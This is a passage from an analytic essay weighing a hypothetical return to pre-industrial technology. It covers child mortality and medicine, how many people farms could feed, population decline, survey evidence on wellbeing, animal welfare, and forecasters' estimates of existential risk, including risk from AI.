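The early gains also relied on industry. Cities cut deaths from diarrhoea and typhoid with iron pipes, steam pumps and chlorine, and railways brought them fresher food. The American record is therefore better evidence about a return to 1924 than about a return to 1750, which would leave people carrying water by hand and boiling it over wood. The table separates measures that people could keep with simple tools from those they would probably lose.

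| Measure | What it needs | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Handwashing, latrines, boiled water | Soap, simple tools, firewood | Diarrhoea, typhoid, infections at birth |
| Oral rehydration | Sugar, salt, clean water | Death from dehydration |
| Cowpox vaccination | Infected cattle, a lancet | Smallpox, if it returned |
| Measles and polio vaccines | Cell cultures, sterile factories, refrigeration | Measles, polio |
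| Antibiotics | Controlled fermentation or a chemical industry | Deaths from pneumonia, sepsis and tuberculosis |
| Neonatal intensive care | Electricity, electronics, advanced drugs | Deaths of very premature babies |

Oral rehydration shows how much knowledge alone can do. A child with severe diarrhoea can die from losing water and salt, and drinking plain water helps little because the inflamed gut absorbs it poorly. Adding sugar and salt to the water helps because sugar helps the gut wall take up sodium, and water follows the sodium. Doctors worked this out only in the 1960s, although any household in 1750 with sugar and salt could have made the solution.

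Germ theory is similarly easy to apply. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. He did not know about germs, and most of his colleagues rejected his advice, but people after a rollback would know why they should wash.

People living after a rollback to the technology of 1750 would also face a different set of diseases than people did then. Smallpox, a major cause of death among children in 1750, now survives only in two laboratories. But HIV, which did not exist among humans in 1750, now infects roughly 40 million people. Without antiretroviral drugs, it would kill most of them and keep spreading.

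Vaccines would be the largest medical loss for children. Epidemiologists estimated in 2024 that fifty years of the World Health Organization's immunisation programme had prevented 154 million deaths, 146 million of them before age 5. Measles vaccination accounted for about 94 million of the 154 million. They attributed 40% of the fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccination, and the rest came from clean water, food, better treatment and other causes. The estimate comes from models that compare the real world with one where nobody was vaccinated, so it depends on how many unvaccinated children would have caught each disease and died.

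The loss would be smaller for foragers. Measles dies out unless several hundred thousand people live in regular contact, so scattered bands would rarely catch it. Gurven and Kaplan report that malaria and tuberculosis were probably also largely absent in two of the groups they studied, the Agta of the Philippines and the Yanomamo of the Amazon, until contact with outsiders brought them. In a farming world of several hundred million people, all these diseases would keep circulating.

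The drugs and machines behind more recent gains would be even harder to keep. NBER's *Why do Death Rates Decline?* summarises work by the economists David Cutler and Ellen Meara, who traced the fall in American mortality since 1960 largely to the treatment of heart disease in old people and the survival of low-birth-weight babies.

Gurven and Kaplan's data include a rough natural experiment on the effects of partial access to modern goods. After the !Kung of southern Africa settled near cattle posts and received government food, their life expectancy at birth rose from 36 to 50. The Ache's rose from 37 to 50 after they settled, got some medical care and suffered much less violence. The Agta's stayed at 21 when they went from foraging to living as landless peasants on degraded land, and they had more malnutrition and infectious disease. Medical knowledge would help a rolled-back society much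 less if its people were hungry.

No society has combined the tools of 1750 with present-day medical knowledge. If such a society stayed well fed, a reasonable guess is that 15% to 30% of its children would die before age 15. The lower end is about Niger's rate today, and the upper end allows for the absence of most vaccines. At 20%, retained knowledge would prevent more than half of the child deaths that a return to the past seems to imply, but child mortality would still be almost five times the present rate.

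### How many people the land could feed

The Haber-Bosch process, which German chemists developed shortly before the First World War, combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of synthetic fertiliser. By most estimates, this fertiliser feeds between 40% and 50% of humanity, or 3.3 to 4.1 billion of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. Researchers calculate the share from how much food the world could grow without the fertiliser, usually assuming that diets and farmland stay roughly the same.

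A rollback would also take away tractors, pesticides and pumped irrigation. Researchers have modelled how a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would affect crop yields, based on how yields now vary with farmers' use of fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. In one model, global yields of the main crops fall by roughly 35% to 48% once stocks of these inputs run out. The losses are largest where farming is most industrial and small in much of Africa.

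These numbers are less catastrophic than they look. More than a third of the calories in the world's crops now go to animal feed, and some of the rest go to fuel. If people ate those crops directly, half of today's harvest could in principle supply about as much food as people now eat. But more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, which could not get enough food without lorries, trains and large ships. There are also too few horses and oxen to replace the tractors, and extra animals would compete with people for the crops. In the United States around 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of the cropland.

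The world had about 800 million people in 1750 and about 2 billion in 1924, when farmers used very little synthetic fertiliser. Neither number is a firm limit on how many people the same technology could feed in future. Farmers now cultivate roughly four times as much land as in 1750, and after a rollback they would keep better crop varieties and the knowledge of why clover and beans restore nitrogen to the soil. They would also inherit eroded fields, depleted aquifers and a warmer climate. A well-organised farming world might feed 2 or 3 billion people with simple tools, but the only world population that has actually lived on 1750's technology was about 800 million.

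Most estimates of the human population before agriculture are in the millions, so Murphy's preferred way of life, foraging, would require today's population to fall by more than 99%.

### Sudden collapse or generations of low fertility

If the world gave up industry within a year or two, billions of people would die. Even if the land could still feed 4 billion, more than 4 billion others would starve or die in the disorder that followed. If it could feed only 800 million, about 7.4 billion would die. People who depend on continuous treatment would be among the first to die, including about 9 million with type 1 diabetes, who survive only briefly without insulin.

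Low fertility could shrink the population without any of these deaths, but it is slow. Let *f* be the number of births per woman, 2.1 the number that keeps a population steady when few children die, and 30 years the length of a generation. The time it takes to go from population N₀ to N₁ is then roughly

T = 30 × ln(N₀/N₁) / ln(2.1/f)

Starting from 8.2 billion, the formula gives these times in years.

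| Births per woman | To 4 billion | To 2 billion | To 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64 | 126 | 207 |
| 1.0 | 29 | 57 | 94 |

The real process would take decades longer, because many people alive today are young and have yet to have children. To bring the population down to 400 million, Skrbina's figure for the year 1200, within the century he allows, women worldwide would have to average about 0.85 births each, starting now. The present average is a little over 2. South Korea has gone below 0.85 without compulsion, but few other places have. China used forced abortions and sterilisations under its one-child policy to pursue a less drastic reduction. If governments tried to force fertility down to 0.85, the coercion would itself do great harm to people's welfare.

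Low fertility would also leave the society old just as its work became more physical. At one birth per woman, with most people living to about 80, half the population or so would eventually be over 55, and older people would have to learn tasks such as ploughing with oxen. To prevent famine, governments would have to keep fertiliser plants, tractors and pumps running until the population was small enough to feed without them, so these would be among the last technologies to go.

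Once the rollback was complete, birth rates would have to rise. If 47% of children died before adulthood, women would need to average more than four births to stop the population from shrinking further. If 20% died, they would need to average a little under three. A culture that had spent a century having one child per family might find even the lower figure difficult to reach.

### Separating rates from counts

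A high death rate in a small population can cause fewer deaths than a low rate in a large one, and both sides of this debate can exploit the difference. Consider a world of 800 million people with 40 births per 1,000 people each year and child mortality of 47%:

800 million × 0.040 × 0.47 ≈ 15 million child deaths a year

If we apply 47% to today's 131 million births instead, we get about 62 million deaths a year. But this assumes 8 billion people living with pre-industrial medicine, and pre-industrial farms could not feed that many. An opponent of rollback who quotes the 62 million figure is counting children who would mostly never be born. A supporter could make the opposite mistake by pointing out that 15 million is less than three times the present number of child deaths, while ignoring that each child would be about eleven times as likely to die.

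The birth rate in this example also depends on life expectancy. In a population of constant size, deaths equal births, and life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate. Forty births per 1,000 therefore mean a life expectancy of 25, towards the low end of Gurven and Kaplan's range. If people kept enough medical knowledge to live for 50 years on average, 20 births per 1,000 would keep the population constant.

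| | Today | Rollback, knowledge lost | Rollback, knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.2 billion | 800 million | 800 million |
| Births per year | 131 million | 32 million | 16 million |
| Deaths before age 15 | 4.3% | 47% | 20% |
| Child deaths per year | 5.6 million | 15 million | 3.2 million |
| Life expectancy at birth | 73 | 25 | 50 |

The figures in the last column are illustrative, but they show how badly a count of deaths can mislead. Fewer children would die each year than die now, even though each child would be almost five times as likely to die in childhood. Similarly, at Sweden's old rate, about 290,000 mothers would die each year in the world that lost its knowledge, only slightly more than in today's world, which has ten times as many people.

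The knowledge-lost world would have about 9.4 million more child deaths a year than today's. An abrupt rollback that killed 4 billion people would cause more deaths than 400 years of that excess. The speed of the transition therefore affects the death toll over the next century more than child mortality afterward does.

### Life-years, quality and double counting

A death at age 2 usually takes away more years of life than a death at 80, so economists and epidemiologists often count life-years, the years people live or would have lived. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, also takes health into account. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as a fraction, so ten years with a disability weighted at 0.8 come to 8 QALYs. Researchers usually get the weights from surveys of how people would trade length of life against health. The weights cover only health, so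 most of what people mean by life satisfaction has to be estimated separately.

In the 2024 vaccine estimate, the 154 million prevented deaths saved 9.0 billion life-years, or about 58 per death. Adding the illness and disability that vaccines prevented raises the total to 10.2 billion years of full health. Two-thirds of the increase comes from polio, which paralyses far more people than it kills. (The modellers used disability-adjusted life-years, a closely related unit that counts health lost instead of health enjoyed.) Deaths therefore make up nearly nine-tenths of the harm from these diseases. The share would be lower for a whole rollback, which would also bring back years of untreated toothache, hernias, cataracts and injuries from childbirth. Surgeons could still use ether as an anaesthetic, because making it takes only alcohol and sulphuric acid.

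The count should also include the medical gains that a rollback would forgo. UNICEF estimates that mortality before age 5 has recently fallen by 1.5% a year, compared with 3.9% a year before 2015. Even at the slower pace, the rate would fall from 3.7% to about 0.8% in a century. But only progress that the baseline world would make should count. UNICEF projects 27.3 million deaths before age 5 between 2025 and 2030 on current trends, and 9.9 million if every country had the average mortality of high-income countries. The difference of 17.4 million deaths is a reason to improve health care now, but the rollback's toll should not include it, because the baseline world is not on course to prevent those deaths.

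Forgone gains are also easy to count twice. Analysts can compare the rolled-back world with today's and then add the future progress it would miss, or they can compare it directly with the future expected without a rollback. The second comparison already includes the missed progress, so adding that progress separately counts the same children's deaths twice.

The same error appears when several causes of death threaten one child. Suppose that without vaccines a child would have a 20% risk of dying from one disease and, independently, a 30% risk of dying from another. Adding the risks gives 50%, but the child can die only once, so the true risk is

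1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%

The vaccine modellers adjusted for this overlap. Deaths from hunger and infection also overlap, because malnutrition weakens children's immunity. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) attributes just over 100,000 deaths a year directly to severe malnutrition and notes that the toll is far greater when infections in malnourished children are included. Adding an estimate of famine deaths to an estimate of deaths from lost medicine would count many of these children twice.

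Life expectancy avoids much of the problem because it includes every death once, whatever the cause. In the knowledge-lost world, the 32 million people born each year will live an average of 25 years, for a total of 800 million life-years. In the knowledge-kept world, 16 million people will live an average of 50 years, for the same total. The totals must match because a population of 800 million lives 800 million life-years every year, however often people die and are replaced. If food fixes the size of the population, preventing child deaths replaces many short lives with fewer long ones and adds no life-years in the long run.

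That result is more a sign of the unit's limits than an excuse for the deaths. The knowledge-lost world would have five times as many dying children and grieving families, and more illness among the survivors. With illustrative health weights of 0.75 for that world and 0.85 for the other, the totals would be 600 million and 680 million QALYs a year, which still doesn't count the families' grief.

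At present life expectancy, the children born in one year today will live about 9.6 billion life-years in total, 8.8 billion more than those born in a year in the knowledge-lost world. About 1.5 billion of the difference arises because the 32 million children born in that world would live for 25 years on average instead of 73. The other 7.2 billion are the life-years of 99 million people who would never be born, and whether their absence is a loss depends on whose welfare counts.

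## Estimating how good life would be in the rolled-back world

Besides counts of death and illness, an estimate of *W* needs some idea of how well people would fare each year in a world nobody has seen, because a farmer may be content while sick, or lonely, frightened or enslaved while healthy.

### Why no past society is a close match

Life in a society with similar tools is an imperfect guide to life after a rollback. People after a rollback would still have medical knowledge, and they would also know that countries can abolish slavery and that women can vote and run governments.

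People living through a rollback would also know what they had lost. A mother in 1750 whose child died of diphtheria might have seen the death as God's will. A mother after a rollback would know that a vaccine had once existed and that people had chosen to give it up. This might deepen her grief or make her hate whoever enforced the choice. Her great-grandchildren might hardly think about the loss, especially if their schools taught them that the old world had been a nightmare.

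The land would also be depleted. Miners have already dug up most of the rich ores near the surface, though ruined cities would supply scrap iron and copper for a long time. Murphy points out on Do the Math that poor countries today have no "virgin Earth to plunder" as rich ones once did. His future foragers would face the same problem, with far fewer large animals to hunt than their ancestors had. They would also be beginners, since hardly anyone today can track an antelope or plough with oxen.

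Finally, somebody would be enforcing the prohibition. Life might be quite pleasant in a village whose elders disapprove of engines, but not if inspectors searched houses for batteries. Evidence about real societies is still the best starting point, but all of it needs to be adjusted for these differences.

### Life satisfaction with little money

The most encouraging evidence for a rollback comes from a survey of people who live mainly by farming, herding, fishing or foraging. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,966 interviews at 19 sites in 18 countries. People rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the average across sites was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala. Four sites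 averaged above 8, as high as the richest countries in the Gallup World Poll or higher. Yet most of the 19 sites had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year.

The survey was fairly well designed for this purpose. The researchers chose the sites to study local knowledge of climate change, so they were not selecting for happy villages. They chose households at random and left out villages that received a lot of aid. Some interviewers explained the question or drew a line to represent the scale, but this made no significant difference to the answers.

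Galbraith and colleagues found that wealth alone explained only about 5% of the differences between individuals, while wealth and village together explained about 35%. Something villagers share therefore seems to matter more than what each of them owns. It could be trust, family ties or contact with nature, but the survey cannot show which.

These villages still use factory-made goods, however. The researchers estimated wealth by counting items such as motorbikes, refrigerators, mobile phones and shotguns. Only six sites had less than $50 worth of these goods per person, and the mean of their averages is 5.6. That is probably a better starting point for a world without factories than 6.8, though it is hardly conclusive. Five of the six are in sub-Saharan Africa, so drought, politics or regional habits in answering surveys could explain their lower scores. The site with the most goods, in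 China's Ordos Desert, averaged only 5.3.

Other small-scale societies also report less satisfaction. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found average satisfaction only slightly above neutral. People in all three often gave health as a reason for their answers, and health is one of the things a rollback would damage most.

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are a closer match for Murphy's proposal. There are about 1,200 of them, and some still hunt, gather and move camp every one to three months. For *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues asked 145 Hadza and 156 people from a provincial Polish town four questions about how happy they were. The Hadza averaged 5.83 on a 7-point scale, about 1.3 points more than the Poles. They also scored higher than samples from 12 other countries, although Americans (5.62)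 and Mexicans (5.68) came close. Happiness was lower at older ages among the Poles but not among the Hadza.

The researchers found participants through other participants, so the sample was not random. Statistical tests also suggested that two of the four questions worked differently in the two groups. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives further reasons for doubt in *Hunter-gatherer happiness*. The survey covers a single foraging society, and the Hadza may have understood the questions, or their own role in the study, differently from the Poles. He also finds the score suspiciously high for people with such poor health and nutrition. This last reason is weaker, because the survey was meant to find out whether people can be happy in those conditions. Still, he says the subject would deserve much more research if dozens of similar studies agreed.

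Another approach is to study the descendants of foragers. Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, found that people report being happier in countries whose populations have more hunter-gatherer ancestry, even after controlling for income. But nearly all of those descendants live in modern states with modern medicine, so this is very weak evidence about life as a forager.

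### What falling income would do

A return to the technology of 1750 might cut the world's average income to about a sixteenth of today's. Economists have argued for fifty years about how much income matters to happiness, and their answers imply very different effects from a fall that large.

The Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin, is that richer people and richer countries report more satisfaction at any given time, but countries that grow faster over the long run don't seem to gain more satisfaction than countries that grow slowly. Stevenson and Wolfers disputed this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found a clear link between income and satisfaction across countries, with no level of income beyond which the link disappeared, and they found that satisfaction rose within countries as their economies grew.

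O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends the paradox, which he and Easterlin tested with data on up to 123 countries. He argues that many critics mistake the effects of recessions and recoveries for long-run trends. Satisfaction falls in a recession and rises afterwards, even if it shows no trend over thirty years. His most striking example is Nigeria, where income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell.

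Suppose a rollback cuts average income to a sixteenth, which means halving it four times. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (2026) estimates that doubling a person's income adds about 0.3 points to their wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10, other things equal. If that also holds in reverse and for whole societies, four halvings would lower average wellbeing by a little over 1 point.

On Easterlin's view, people compare themselves with their neighbours and with their own past, so if everyone became poor together, later generations might be about as satisfied as we are. But his data don't rule out a large loss of satisfaction. O'Connor says that even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise satisfaction by 1 point. Over a century, that extra growth would make income 2.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been, so by the same relationship,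 cutting income to a sixteenth would lower satisfaction by about 2.8 points. The links that he and Easterlin found among both richer and poorer countries were not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries that were getting richer. Falls in income seem to hurt more than rises help, probably because people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. When communism collapsed, incomes dropped sharply in many countries, and life satisfaction fell in Russia and Hungary, two of the few places with data from before the collapse. People who lived through a rollback would probably suffer more from being poor than descendants who had always been poor.

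### Missing respondents and shifting scales

In a society where 47% of children die before adulthood, surveys of adults' life satisfaction can include only the 53% who survived. Murphy overlooks this when he offers as consolation for the deaths that surviving forager children are well adjusted. Multiplying satisfaction by life expectancy accounts for the years the dead children lose, but not for their suffering as they die.

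Galbraith and colleagues asked only heads of households about their satisfaction, so they missed children and probably most people too ill to run a home. If, for illustration, a tenth of all years lived were spent seriously ill at a satisfaction of 3, and the rest at 6.8, the true average would be about 6.4. Such surveys already include bereaved parents, so adding their grief separately would count it twice. But child mortality at these sites is probably far below 47%, so the answers reflect much less grief than a deep rollback would cause.

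Respondents may also use the scale differently. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares three large surveys and finds that African countries scored 1.8 points higher on life satisfaction in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's, although both asked the same question. In another survey, Egypt came near the top on life satisfaction but near the bottom when the same people placed themselves on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. The paper treats research on what makes people more or less satisfied as more reliable than the rankings. An estimate for the rolled-back world should therefore rely less on average scores from other countries and more on how particular losses, such as illness or bereavement, affect people.

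Even one person's scale may change over time. Fabian et al. (2024) interviewed 100 people in the United Kingdom at length and found that many never use the top of the scale, and that major shocks seem to change what its points mean to them. A rollback would be one of the largest shocks in history, so it could change what people mean by the same rating.

If people in a poor village report a 7, they may have adapted, so that they are as content as richer people who report a 7. Or they may have set a lower standard for a 7 because they know of few better lives, in which case they feel worse than richer people who give the same score. Economists call the second possibility rescaling. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, tried to correct for it by comparing how satisfied people remember having been with what people reported at the time. On their corrected measure,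 Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although reported satisfaction stayed flat.

Ukraine is a more troubling case because average reported satisfaction there was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, while the corrected measure fell. Prati and Senik acknowledge that nobody has yet separated adaptation from rescaling, and they suspect that both occur. Still, if people in a country at war can report the same satisfaction as before, people in a rolled-back society could report 5.5 and be much worse off than we are.

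### Height, violence and bondage

Physical evidence avoids these problems, though it covers only part of wellbeing. Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* compares foragers with people in rich countries today. In six of seven forager societies with data on men's height, the average man was shorter than 5 feet 3 inches, compared with 5 feet 9 inches for American men. Height is a useful sign of childhood nutrition, but some forager groups are short partly for genetic reasons.

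Foragers were often violent too. Karnofsky gives yearly rates of violent death for three nomadic societies, ranging from 42 per 100,000 people among the !Kung to 330 among the Murngin of Australia. His estimates for today's world range from 7.4 to 35.4. He also finds that most forager societies barred women from leadership. Foragers may have had less leisure than is commonly believed. An early estimate that the !Kung worked 12 to 19 hours a week left out cooking, carrying water and making tools, which bring the total to well over 40 hours. Karnofsky marks friendship, freedom, mental health and meaning as unknown, so his comparison leaves out important parts of life.

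A return to farming with simple tools could also bring back forced labor. In 1750, about half of Russia's peasants were serfs of private landlords, and traders shipped tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year. Without machines, landowners would again need a lot of manual labor, and a shrinking population would make workers scarce. After the Black Death, the shortage of workers helped peasants in western Europe win better terms, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. Memories of abolition and democracy would help people resist bondage, as would weapons if the enforcers were not the only ones who had them.

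Karnofsky's *Has Life Gotten Better?* combines such evidence into one long-run curve of quality of life. He thinks that life got worse when farming began, changed in unclear ways until the Industrial Revolution, and then improved quickly to its present high point. If so, people returned to 1200 or 1750 would be worse off than both foragers and people today. But he calls the curve a subjective guess. He based most of it on estimates of income per person and gave foragers a somewhat arbitrary bonus for their more equal societies, so it cannot be independent evidence that income makes life better. He also says that better data on slavery, happiness and mental health could change his mind, and could even lead him to think that people should try to undo technological advancement.

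### How much a year of life is worth

To combine length of life with satisfaction, we need a neutral level, the level of wellbeing at which a stretch of life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Economists use a unit called the WELLBY, which is one point of wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. If a person lives *L* years at average satisfaction *S*, and the neutral level is *N*, the value of that life to them is

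L × (S − N)

The baseline world has a life expectancy of 73 years and an average score of about 5.5 on Gallup's ladder. In an illustrative rolled-back world, people live 33 years on average, within the range for foragers, and report the 6.8 that Galbraith and colleagues found.

| Neutral level | 73 years at 5.5 | 33 years at 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401.5 | 224.4 |
| 2 | 255.5 | 158.4 |
| 5 | 36.5 | 59.4 |

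The longer life is clearly better at a neutral level of 0 or 2, but the shorter one is better at 5. If 5 is neutral, an average year today is worth only half a point, so living forty more of them does little good. To find the break-even value, set the two lives equal:

73 × (5.5 − N) = 33 × (6.8 − N), so N ≈ 4.4

Researchers have tried to find the neutral level through surveys. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) lists eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Six are below 4.4 and so favour the longer life in this example. Several of the surveys are unpublished, and most had about a hundred respondents or fewer.

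Estimates depend heavily on what people are asked. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, but the point of balance between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. The lowest estimate came from Ghana and Kenya, where interviewers asked at what point life is worse than dying. Questions about death may give answers that are too low, because someone whose life is currently bad for them might still want to live for the sake of their children or in the hope that things will improve.

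The theoretical arguments don't settle the matter either. Dupret and Plant note that 5 is a principled choice, since someone in the middle of the scale is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But many people report less than 5, and this choice implies that extending their lives makes things worse. A neutral level of 0 implies that even a life of constant agony could not be bad. Anything in between avoids both results but looks arbitrary. The answer may also depend on what wellbeing is. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters has a good reason to choose the middle of a happiness scale. Someone who thinks that life satisfaction matters could let people decide for themselves when their lives are worth continuing.

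A supporter of rollback could adopt 5 and win the comparison in the table. However, they would then have to accept that it is a mistake to save the life of someone who will always report 4, and a survey average is a weak reason to accept that.

The other numbers matter as much as the neutral level. The table's 5.5 comes from Gallup's ladder question, while Galbraith and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, which people usually rate higher. They found that the latest World Values Survey, which also asks about satisfaction, averaged 1.0 point above Gallup in the same countries. The next table shows the break-even neutral level when one or two inputs change. The longer life is better whenever the neutral level is below that figure.

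| Change to the example | Break-even neutral level |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.4 |
| Rolled-back satisfaction of 5.6, as at the six sites with the fewest goods | 5.4 |
| Baseline satisfaction of 6.5, to match the question | 6.3 |
| Rolled-back life expectancy of 50, with medical knowledge kept | 2.7 |
| Life expectancy of 50 and baseline satisfaction of 6.5 | 5.8 |

With a life expectancy of 50 and the average neutral level of 2.82, the rolled-back world comes out slightly ahead. It falls clearly behind when the same survey question is used for both worlds. The best case for the rolled-back world therefore depends on medical knowledge surviving and on a mismatch between two surveys.

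### Farmed and wild animals

The estimates so far leave out animals. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, many raised in crowded sheds that depend on cheap grain, electric ventilation and drugs. A society with the tools of 1750 could not run such sheds and would keep far fewer animals, mostly outdoors, though it would work its horses and oxen hard. Karnofsky calls the rise of factory farming "a massive negative development" but leaves animals out of his curve because they make the total for all sentient beings hard to judge.

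Including farmed chickens could change the estimate substantially. Suppose that 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, that each lives at 3 points below neutral, and that a chicken's welfare counts for a tenth of a human's. Together they then lose the equivalent of 7.5 billion human points a year. At a neutral level of 2 and an average satisfaction of 5.5, today's 8.2 billion people gain about 29 billion points, so the chickens' loss offsets about a quarter of the human gain. These numbers are illustrative, and the weight for a chicken is little more than a guess. But a ban on factory farming would achieve most of the same benefit for chickens without bringing back child deaths, so this benefit counts little in favor of a rollback under the earlier test of what it adds to narrower measures.

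The effect on wild animals is even harder to estimate. If the human population fell to 800 million, forest and grassland would probably spread over abandoned fields, and wild animals would become more numerous. But if 2 or 3 billion people farmed with low yields, they might need nearly as much land as farmers use now, and wild animals might gain little.

Some philosophers doubt that more wildlife would be good for the animals themselves, though many people would welcome it. Most species produce many more young than can survive, and the rest starve, freeze or get eaten, often within days. On this view, more wild animals would mean more suffering. Others reply that very young animals may feel little, that a quick death need not outweigh a good life, and that we know almost nothing about what it is like to be a fish or a beetle.

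The effect on insects could determine the result of the calculation. By one common rough estimate, about 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time. If a rollback increased that number by 1% and each insect counted for a millionth of a person, the increase would matter as much as adding 100 billion people. Nobody knows whether insects feel anything, or whether their lives are good or bad, so it is disputed even whether the total effect on animals would be good or bad.

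### Ranges for several scenarios

A single figure for welfare in the rolled-back world would hide all of these uncertainties. A better approach is to describe several versions of that world, give each a low and a high estimate, and check whether the ranking stays the same across these estimates.

The analyst first specifies what tools and knowledge people have and who enforces the prohibition, because "life in 1750" is too vague for a satisfaction estimate. They then take survey results from the most similar present-day societies, all from the same survey question, and adjust them for losses such as illness, grief and bondage. Next they multiply by life expectancy, using two or more neutral levels. Each calculation must use the same neutral level for both worlds and for *V*, the value of the future.

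The table shows possible results. The baseline range of 5.8 to 6.5 adds 0.3 to 1.0 points to Gallup's 5.5 to allow for the difference between the questions. The other satisfaction ranges are illustrative guesses informed by the evidence above. The last two columns give WELLBYs per person born.

| Scenario | Life expectancy | Satisfaction | Neutral level 2 | Neutral level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
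| Baseline | 73 | 5.8 to 6.5 | 277 to 329 | 58 to 110 |
| Farming, knowledge kept, mild rule | 50 | 5.5 to 7.0 | 175 to 250 | 25 to 100 |
| Farming, knowledge kept, harsh rule | 40 | 3.5 to 5.0 | 60 to 120 | −60 to 0 |
| Farming, knowledge lost | 25 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 50 to 100 | −25 to 25 |
| Foraging | 33 | 5.0 to 7.0 | 99 to 165 | 0 to 66 |

If the neutral level is 2, even the worst baseline estimate is better than the best rolled-back one, so more precise surveys would probably not change the ranking. If it is 5, the baseline estimates overlap with those for mild rule and slightly with those for foraging, so either could be better than the baseline. The average life under harsh rule would then be neutral at best.

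Someone who needs one number for the inequality can then weight the scenarios by probability. For example, if mild and harsh rule were equally likely, the midpoints at a neutral level of 2 would average about 151 WELLBYs per birth, half of the baseline's 303. The yearly total in each world is average satisfaction above the neutral level multiplied by population. Animals should have separate estimates, because guesses about insects would dominate a combined total.

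Life during the transition needs a separate estimate, because all the rows above describe settled societies, where nobody remembers having been richer. A nurse who spends her career watching her hospital close, ward by ward, would probably be less satisfied than her grandparents or her grandchildren. If the rollback took a century, several generations would live through something similar.

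## Estimating how much existential risk would be removed, and for how long

In the inequality, the benefit of a rollback comes from raising *p*, the probability that humanity survives the century, and from keeping people safer afterwards. Every figure for *p* is a judgement, because there are no past human extinctions to estimate it from, whereas demographers can count child deaths.

### What forecasters expect

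From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They estimated the chances of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and of catastrophe at 20%, while the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. The economist Matt Clancy later used these forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) to assess whether a pause in science would do more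 good than harm.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Rose Hadshar, who summarised those results with the institute, puts the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. She also compares the superforecasters' estimates with those the philosopher Toby Ord published in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ratio |
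|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| All causes | 1% | 17% | 17 |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher because they cover twenty more years and include collapses from which humanity never recovers, but that can't explain most of a 330-fold difference. His estimates for old dangers are close to the superforecasters'. Their enormous disagreement is about new dangers, for which there is little history to go on.

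Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's forecasts much in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by persuading people. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

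The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to anyone's view of long-run risk, so the experts' smaller error on AI doesn't show that their extinction forecasts are better.

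The AI results still matter indirectly. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median chance of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they put the chance at 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence (defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much) arrives by 2070. Someone who expects such systems soon should therefore not use the lower figure unadjusted.

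Both groups' estimates are also open to doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. One of the institute's employees thought that tournament participants were less prone to this effect, but could only guess how much less.

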